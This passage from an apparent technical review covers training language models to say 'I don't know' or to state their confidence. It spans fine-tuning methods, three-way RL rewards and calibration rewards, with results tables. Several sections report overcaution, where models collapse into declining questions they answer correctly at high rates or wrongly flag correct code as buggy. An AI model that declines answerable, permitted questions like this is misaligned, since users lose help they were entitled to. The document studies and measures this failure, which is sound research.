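Here K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. Accuracy fell even on questions that the original model answered correctly under every prompt. After training only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, the model got just 56 percent of these questions right, compared with 96 percent if training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, so training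 on unfamiliar locations could cause more mistakes about who founded a company.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that when a model has nothing that connects a question to its answer, it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. It then gives that sort of answer to new unfamiliar questions.

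Kang and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The training targets for familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the fine-tuned model tended to choose the right letter when the subject was familiar, and its answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became more obscure. For trivia questions, they used "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar examples, and the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets at random, the model gave that reply equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. Adding more "I don't know" examples to the training data is therefore not enough to make a model selective.

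Kaplan and colleagues (2026), discussed in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), instead attribute the errors to forgetting, because new facts interfere with those already stored. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites evidence that the names in newly learned facts become more probable in unrelated contexts. Either imitation or interference could explain why the model in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment got worse at recalling well-known facts, and either would be a reason to keep unfamiliar facts out of fine-tuning.

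Gekhman and colleagues found that either removing the unknown examples or stopping training early prevented most of the damage. Replacing the answers to those examples with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers further. When half the training examples were unknown, the model trained on the original answers got 43 percent of all test questions right. The model trained on the replaced answers attempted 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to 36 and wrong ones from 57 to 22, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

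A filter that keeps only the facts a model knows best would discard useful training examples. Training on facts that the model got right under some prompts but not others gave an overall accuracy of 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for facts it always got right. Nearly all the gain came on test questions of the same kind, which the model got right under only some prompts.

### When the labels contradict each other

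Plain relabelling also makes models decline questions they could answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that relabelling cut the share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 45 to 29 percent in one case, and they identify two causes.

The first problem is that very similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" when asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in. That is correct, so the training example keeps the answer. If the model also answers "Chicago" for Chicago Rockford International Airport, it is wrong, and the target becomes "I don't know". The model represents the two questions almost identically, so training pushes it both to answer and to decline, and it may end up declining the O'Hare question too.

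The labels can also go out of date during training, because fine-tuning changes which answers a model can produce even when it adds no facts. For example, a model may at first say that one Scottish league team has a name ending in "United", then start to give the reference answer, three, partway through training, while its target is still "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues checked this by briefly training Llama 3 on questions it already answered well. Among the MMLU questions where it had assigned the right option a probability below 50 percent, that probability rose for 69 percent, though many of these increases may have been too small to change the answer.

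Their method, CRaFT, starts with this short rehearsal. It removes unknown questions on which the model improved during the rehearsal, since their labels are likely to become outdated. It then keeps the known questions on which the model's sampled answers agree most and the unknown questions on which they agree least, so that fewer near-identical questions get opposite targets. Finally, it fine-tunes the original model with four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one. The table gives the results on TriviaQA in percent, including those for a version without the rehearsal.

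| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2 7B Chat* | | | |
| Original | 54.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Plain relabelling | 41.3 | 18.3 | 40.4 |
| CRaFT without rehearsal | 45.2 | 20.5 | 34.3 |
| Full CRaFT | 38.5 | 12.9 | 48.6 |
| *Llama 3 8B Instruct* | | | |
| Original | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Plain relabelling | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT without rehearsal | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 |
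| Full CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

The full CRaFT method declined more questions than plain relabelling, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a fix for over-abstention. It gave fewer right answers but also made fewer errors. Selecting questions by agreement recovered some right answers, but adding the rehearsal lost them again.

Whether the full CRaFT method scores highest depends on the penalty for wrong answers, L. Zhu and colleagues score each model as its right answers minus R/W times its wrong answers, where R and W are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. This is the earlier scoring rule with L set to R/W, so the original model always scores zero. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, L is about 2, and full CRaFT scores highest. With L at 1, the original Llama 3, which never declined, would have narrowly beaten every trained version. Training would still have helped the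 weaker Llama 2 a good deal, because it had fewer right answers to lose.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* later combined CRaFT with training to refuse harmful requests and found that the order mattered. Models lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy when the safety training came first, but kept both when they were first trained with CRaFT to admit ignorance.

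A more recent method weights each training example by how often the model answers the question correctly. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) takes five answers from the model to each question and sets the weight to the number of right answers plus one, divided by six. A fact the model always gets right therefore counts six times as much as one it never gets right. The target includes a special "I don't know" marker, placed after the correct answer, only when all five answers are wrong. The paper compares this method with a version of R-Tuning that uses the same marker, both on a small Llama 3.2 model. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

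| Questions | Right answers marked, R-Tuning | Right answers marked, weighted method | Wrong answers marked, R-Tuning | Wrong answers marked, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (HaluEval) | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| School science (SciQ) | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The new method marks far fewer right answers as uncertain than R-Tuning does, but it also leaves many more errors unmarked. If a marked answer counts as an abstention, R-Tuning scores higher on the medical questions when the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.3 of the credit for a right answer. On school science, where the model gets most questions right, the penalty has to exceed about 1.2 times that credit.

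### Long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of facts, and the model may know only some of them. For example, one response in LIMA, a widely used set of carefully written training responses, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a claim about brain cells, and few models are likely to have learned that reference. Labelling the whole response "unknown" would waste the rest of its content. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each claim separately.

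Their method, UNIT, measures how uncertain the model is about a claim by looking at the words it might have written at each point. UNIT divides the probability of the words that would keep the claim's meaning by the combined probability of those words and any that would contradict it. If the model spreads its probability over several different figures for the population of Paris, this ratio is low. UNIT multiplies the ratios across the claim and subtracts the result from 1 to get the uncertainty. It treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar.

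One version cuts these claims and has another language model rewrite the rest as a fluent answer. The other leaves the answer alone and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. If there are more than ten such claims, it adds a general warning instead.

Cutting made answers more truthful in every combination of model and training data Wu and colleagues tried. With the largest set of expert answers as training data, it raised the share of true claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies from 50 to 71 percent, but lowered the model's informativeness score from 15.6 to 10. That score is based on how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a baseline model. The larger Qwen2.5-14B gained only 5 points of truthfulness and lost 8 of informativeness on biographies, though its answers on a more varied set of subjects became more informative. The judge was told to ignore whether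 claims were true, so invented details counted as information, and some of the measured loss came from removing them.

These models were trained for only three passes over the data, so stopping early may not be enough when the answers are long, even though it protected Gekhman and colleagues' model on short questions.

Listing the uncertain claims had no significant effect on informativeness, but the lists did little to separate false claims from true ones. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that were listed and the share of true claims that were not, and got between 50 and 55 percent, where 50 is chance. A reader who checked only the listed claims would miss many of the errors. The models had learned to report their uncertainty moderately well, but the uncertainty measure was a poor guide to which claims were false. Even with the best possible cutoff, it rarely scored above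 65 percent.

Becker and colleagues replace this measure with direct questions. For each claim in a training response, their method, Recall Rewrite, asks the model five questions before fine-tuning and takes two answers to each. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Another model then removes the claims that fail, or writes a refusal if too little is left. This takes far more computation than UNIT. The table compares the methods on Qwen 3 4B, which described 500 people with Wikipedia pages and 500 more varied subjects. The counts of unsupported claims were calculated from the published percentages.

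| Training data | Declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | | | |
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| UNIT, cutting | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| *Varied subjects* | | | |
| Original responses | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 |
| UNIT, cutting | 0 | 8,111 | about 1,900 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 |

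UNIT's improvement came with almost no loss of usefulness here. Moving from UNIT to Recall Rewrite removed about 4,100 unsupported claims about people and 2,500 supported ones, so the change is worthwhile if the harm of a false claim is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a true one. On the varied subjects, which the model knew better, the same change removed almost three supported claims for every unsupported one. A standard factuality score does not reflect this loss because it counts a refusal as a perfect answer. Recall Rewrite raised that score from 34 to 76 on the biographies.

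Another experiment by Becker and colleagues shows how much refusals depend on the other training examples. They trained three models with the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary responses, changing only which claims the ordinary responses contained. The model whose ordinary responses contained only claims it already knew declined 214 of the 500 biographies, while the one whose responses contained only claims it hadn't known declined 4. The refusals seem to have worked only when the rest of the data didn't reward guessing, much as Kang and colleagues' account would predict.

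Recall Rewrite also made the model decline 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, where there was no fact to get wrong. The model's score on a programming test did not fall.

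## Reinforcement learning that pays for "I don't know"

Fine-tuning on relabelled examples relies on testing the model beforehand, and the labels can go out of date as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the questions during training, so the scores reflect what it can do at that point. To encourage abstention, developers use a three-way reward, commonly 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Some researchers set a larger penalty for errors.

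### One training step

Most of this research uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares responses to the same question, as the training by Terven and colleagues does. In each step, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and a program or another language model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's "advantage". Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes their size but not their sign.

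Suppose a model responds eight times to a question about the date of a treaty and abstains in three of those responses. The table shows the advantages before the division, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

| Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average score | Advantage, right | Advantage, abstained | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
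| 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.375 | 1.375 | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | −0.625 | – | 0.625 | −0.375 |

An abstention scores 0, so training makes it more likely whenever the group's average score is negative. Here that happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. With a penalty of L, it happens when the share of right answers among the attempts is below the answer threshold, L/(1 + L). If L were 3, abstentions would become more likely even in the first row, because three right answers out of five is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.75. Right answers are reinforced in every row that has any, so a single step can make both right answers and abstentions more likely and wrong answers less likely.

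*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and the model soon almost stopped abstaining. With a three-way reward, it kept abstaining on some questions.

A group of eight responses can't teach a model when to abstain if all of them abstain, because every advantage is then zero and the reward has no effect. The same is true if none of them abstains, because there is no abstention to reinforce.

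### Fewer errors for a few right answers

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, both with and without retrieved documents. The table gives percentages averaged over the four sets. R-Tuning here means fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Model and training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
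|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | | |
| Original | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| *Qwen2.5 7B* | | | | |
| Original | 22.7 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 37.7 | 35.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

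A developer who didn't care about abstention would use the right-or-wrong reward. Compared with that, the three-way reward led to 6 to 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In the most favourable case, the threshold is 0.13. Compared with the original models, the three-way reward appears to lose almost no right answers.

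Reinforcement learning was also more selective than R-Tuning. Without documents, Qwen made a similar number of errors after either method, but it gave almost twice as many right answers after reinforcement learning. The difference was greater on school mathematics, which was not in the training data. The model declined 91 percent of the problems after R-Tuning. After training with the three-way reward, it declined fewer than 3 percent and was slightly more accurate than before training.

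Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding "I don't know" only on questions the model had failed to answer correctly in all 256 attempts. This did slightly worse than the simple three-way reward. They attribute this to the fixed labels, which don't change as the model learns.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Raising a from −0.5 to 0 and then 0.5 raises this threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 0.75. On CRAG with documents, Llama's right answers fell from 57.7 to 56.6 and then 50.5 percent, and its wrong ones from 26.9 to 19.4 and then 15.8 percent. Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral value of 0, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which gives both equal weight. The model trained with 0.5 would score highest if wrong answers had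 more than about 1.7 times the weight of right ones, and the model trained with −0.5 would score highest if they had less than about 0.15 times the weight.

### Training for a particular penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether models can adjust their caution when told the penalty for a wrong answer, an ability that would make training unnecessary. It tested 11 leading models of the time on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong one. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. On the mathematics problems, their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, and many would have scored higher by never answering.

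GPT-5 and Grok 4 responded better to a stated penalty in Kalai and colleagues' experiment with SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. A mathematics problem may produce less uncertainty in a model, because the model can always work through the steps to some answer.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained separate versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties from 0 to 20, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The model solved logic puzzles in which it had to work out which of five to seven islanders were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2 percent, and the model declined about 60 percent of the hard puzzles but only about 10 percent of the easy ones. It still solved 77.5 percent of all the puzzles, compared with roughly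 82 percent without a penalty.

A penalty of 10 brought errors below 1 percent. At 20, the model declined every puzzle.

Mohamadi and colleagues also used abstention to pass questions from one model to another. A puzzle goes first to the model trained with a penalty of 10. Each time a model abstains, the puzzle goes to the one trained with the next lower penalty (5, 2, 1 and then 0). The chain solved 88 percent of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 calls, more than any single model solved and more than taking the most common of several answers did. But the last model hardly ever abstains, so most of the other 12 percent were presumably errors. Stopping the chain earlier, or passing the remaining puzzles to a person, would keep more of the protection that abstention gives.

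The same penalty can affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They scored a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Granite right / wrong / abstained | Qwen right / wrong / abstained |
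|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7 to 78 percent is far too large to be chance. Qwen became cautious gradually. With the highest abstention reward, it gave 13 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than with the lowest.

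On open-ended mathematics problems, the same method failed to teach Granite to abstain. Before training, the model said "I don't know" on only 0.03 percent of problems, so its groups of eight responses almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on problems in which a random 30 percent of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35 percent right and 26 percent wrong and declined the rest. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 54 percent wrong. But the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which never abstained, got 66 percent right and 34 percent wrong. Compared with that model, the one taught to abstain gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred problems.

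### Paying for an explanation of what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give a model extra reward when it abstains and also says what is missing from the question. One of their examples defines x through an equation and asks for x² + y, and the useful reply points out that y is undefined. During training, a small language model compares the explanation with a reference.

| Response | Score if the question has an answer | Score if it has none |
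|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model would have a 50 percent chance of solving a problem if the problem had a solution. If the model can identify what is missing, declining has the higher expected score only when the chance that the problem is unsolvable exceeds 60 percent. If it can't, that chance has to exceed 83 percent. As with the repair by Song and colleagues, the reward still favours guessing on questions that clearly have an answer.

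The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples with written-out reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on problems, about 30 percent of which were unanswerable. The table shows results, in percent, on a test drawn mainly from AbstentionBench.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
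| Original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 detected unanswerable questions better than the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Liang and colleagues say that it kept its performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. Compared with the version trained without unanswerable questions, it gave about 10 fewer right answers and about 10 fewer wrong ones per hundred answerable questions. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned, the two versions would score almost the same on those questions, and Abstain-R1 would come out ahead overall because it can spot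 unanswerable ones. But for a user who can easily check and discard a wrong answer, losing the 10 right answers would matter more than avoiding the 10 wrong ones.

The extra reward for explanations contributed less than one would expect from the design. Without it, the model still explained 50 percent of the unanswerable questions correctly. That figure fell to 8.5 percent when the researchers left out the supervised fine-tuning, so most of the skill came from imitating written examples.

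### Why a model ends up answering everything or nothing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that a model trained with a high penalty for wrong answers may stop answering even the questions it nearly always gets right, which in principle it should still answer. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on school mathematics problems. The model got 70.1 percent of its answers right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Before training, it abstained on 2 percent of problems.

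| Penalty | Compared with break-even | Answer threshold | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | a quarter | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 times | 0.90 | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the two lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems it usually got wrong. On nearly every problem, its average accuracy across all problems determined whether it answered.

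This happens because an update that makes "I don't know" more likely on a hard problem also changes weights that the model uses for easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover in a logic task where the model judges whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. At the start of training, an update on one class of statements shifted the model's verdicts on both classes by about the same amount. The model eventually learns finer distinctions, but by then it may have stopped answering.

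Even with a penalty above break-even, a model can still keep answering if it gets better at the task quickly enough. With the penalty of 2.93, accuracy on the answered problems passed the threshold of 0.75 within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. With the penalty of 9.38, accuracy had to reach 0.90 but peaked at 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, and the model stopped answering within 80 steps. The decline reinforces itself because a model that answers less often also gets less practice.

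The logic task tested this explanation directly. Some runs rewarded only answers that a checker accepted. Matched runs rewarded answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, so the average reward was the same at the start but the model gained nothing by improving. Among nine pairs of runs that began below break-even, five of the checked runs survived, while all nine randomly rewarded runs collapsed.

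The break-even rule also explains the results of Jha and colleagues. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the break-even abstention reward is 2p − 1, where p is the model's accuracy. Granite started at 46.8 percent accuracy, so its break-even reward was about −0.06. It kept answering when the abstention reward was −0.25 and mostly stopped when it was 0. Qwen started at 67.5 percent, so its break-even reward was 0.35. That was above every value the researchers tried, and Qwen never collapsed into abstaining.

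Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of trivia questions where answering everything would lose points. On 500 other questions of a kind the model handled well, the median probability that it would try to answer fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94 percent of the time. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

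Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but Che and colleagues prove that this penalty has little effect once the model has almost stopped answering. If q is the probability that the model answers, the reward's effect on its tendency to answer and the penalty's pull back towards the starting model are both scaled by q(1 − q), so both almost vanish when q is near zero. If a model starts out answering 99 percent of the time, the pull is about 800 times weaker at q = 0.0001 than at q = 0.5, even though the model has drifted much further.

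A collapsed model can therefore stay collapsed for a long time. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000. The models in these experiments had to choose between answering and refusing in their first token, so models that abstain in their own words may collapse at a different speed.

The average reward rises during such a collapse. If a model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, it averages −0.6 per question by answering everything and 0 by abstaining on everything. A developer watching only the reward would think training was going well, so coverage needs monitoring too.

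Dividing by the standard deviation can also override the threshold the developer chose. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. After the division, the answer's advantage is about 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The threshold is therefore 0.5, even if the developer intended 0.9, and training would encourage the model to answer a question that it gets right only 60 percent of the time.

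TruthRL avoided collapse even though it used standard GRPO. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was already 1, so GRPO's division could not change the threshold, and that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. The published results support the second explanation. When given documents, the original models were right on 53 and 56 percent of the CRAG test questions they answered, just above the 50 percent threshold.

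### Overpaying for the honest verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov found similar spillover in a code-reviewing task, where the safe verdict, "correct", can hide a fault. A model read a short Python function and called it either "correct" or "buggy". If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the function failed. In one example, a formula for the nth term of a sequence contained n − 2 instead of n − 1, so it returned 7 instead of 9 on one input. A program can confirm such a failure, but passing some tests doesn't prove that a function is correct. The model therefore received a fixed reward of 0.3 for "correct", even on faulty programs, and a larger or smaller reward for a confirmed bug.

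Before reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model found a working input in 73.5 percent of its attempts, so the break-even reward for a confirmed bug was about 0.41. The table shows its verdicts and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini after 100 training steps, with the reward given as a multiple of each model's break-even value.

| Pay for a confirmed bug | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
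|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 times break-even | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 2 times | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 times | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

When the reward for finding bugs was too small, the models judged every program correct. When it was too large, they called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though they earned nothing for doing so. Training on the buggy programs had also shifted their verdicts on the correct ones. On an even mix of correct and buggy programs, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 73 percent to about 77 percent at twice the break-even reward, then fell to 69 percent at three times. Each of these results comes from a single run.

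### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for checked attempts at first and reducing it once the model has improved. They tested this only on the logic task. In the harder version, the honest verdict was that a statement did not follow from the facts, and the model had to support it with a list of everything that did. In three runs that began with a low reward, the rate of honest verdicts on such statements fell to between 4 and 15 percent and reached only 20 to 47 percent after 160 steps. In three other runs, the researchers first rewarded only verdicts that a checker could confirm, which raised the model's success rate from 66 to 77 percent. After they cut the reward to the same low level, the rate of honest verdicts never fell below 67 percent and finished at 78 to 82 percent.

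For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. In the mathematics experiment, training with the smallest penalty raised accuracy to 79 percent within 60 steps. By the break-even rule, this would have raised the highest tolerable penalty from 2.34 to about 3.8, so a penalty of 9.38 would still have been too high. Bottman and Oblomkov also describe a method by Arora and colleagues (2026) that continuously adjusts the reward for a safe fallback to keep it at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate.

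In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead change how the algorithm compares responses. They first trained models with a fixed abstention reward of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, where a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. On mathematics, Qwen3 8B almost never abstained at any of these rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, which was much weaker at mathematics, ended up abstaining on almost every question when the reward was 0.5 or 0.8.

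UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other and calculates the advantage of abstentions separately. It multiplies the advantage of a right answer by

W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U,

where R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses in the group. For two right answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers, this factor is 0.16, so abstentions gain a little. For one right answer, six abstentions and one wrong answer, it is −0.34, so abstentions lose ground even though half of the attempts were wrong. This pushes back against collapse as abstentions become common.

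On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the original Llama got 46 percent right and 54 percent wrong. With a fixed abstention reward of 0.8, it got about 7 percent right and 5 percent wrong, according to the published scores. With UCPO it got 45 percent right and 29 percent wrong, avoiding nearly half of its errors while losing almost no right answers. UCPO lost more right answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 27 percent right and 73 percent wrong after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 11 percent right and 20 percent wrong after UCPO. Losing 16 points of right answers to avoid 53 points of errors is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

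UCPO also discards every group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer, so it gets no direct signal from questions the model always gets wrong, where abstaining would help most. And it couldn't easily correct a model that has already collapsed into abstaining, because the groups would contain hardly any answers.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward of 1, 0 and −1 but adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts in the group. Abstentions gain 0.2 when the group has two right answers and three wrong ones, and 0.6 when it has one right and four wrong. *TIAR* adds this term after the algorithm has calculated the other advantages. When Pan and colleagues added it to the reward instead, it raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the encouragement for the few right answers.

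The adjustment is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is when abstentions already have a positive advantage. It therefore strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold. On AbstentionBench, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions in a single training run, about what chance would produce. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 times its normal size made both abstention and accuracy much worse, while 0.5 times worked reasonably well. The abstract of *TIAR* reports the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but the discussion of the main results names only three, each for only one of the two models.

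Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold to that confidence afterwards.

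## Training models to say how sure they are

A model that always answers and reports its confidence gives the user answers that an abstaining model would withhold. At a threshold of 0.75, the hypothetical model declined 40 of its 100 questions. If it hedged on those 40 instead, the user would receive 16 more right answers and 24 more wrong ones, all marked as doubtful. The 60 answers without a hedge would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the hedged ones.

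Whether a doubtful answer is better than none depends on what the user can do with it. Someone tracing a quotation can search for the suggested author and soon find out if the model was right. A user who can't check the answer may trust it too much.

### Confidence as part of the answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to train a language model to say how sure it is, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, solved arithmetic problems and gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage or a word. For 952 − 55, for example, it answered 897 and gave 61 percent, or "medium". The training target was the model's accuracy on that type of problem, so if it solved 61 percent of such subtractions, the target was 61 percent for every one of them. A model can meet this target by recognizing the type of problem, even if it can't tell which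 of its answers are wrong.

Developers can also read a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, but this fails when a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a French city might give "Lyon" a probability of only 5 percent, though the answer is certainly right. A stated confidence avoids this problem and also works for systems whose internal probabilities are unavailable, such as those that use outside sources.

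### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train stated confidence with reinforcement learning, so the feedback comes from whether each particular answer was right. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and finally gives a number q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

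c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap between confidence and outcome is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the model has a true chance p of being right, its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

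The last form shows why honesty is optimal. The average reward is highest, at p², when q equals p, and any gap between the two lowers it by the square of the gap. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
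| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Together, the first and last rows match the three-way reward with a penalty of 1. A model that states zero confidence scores 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, the same as for abstaining. A model that states full confidence gains one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. RLCR also lets the model state any confidence in between.

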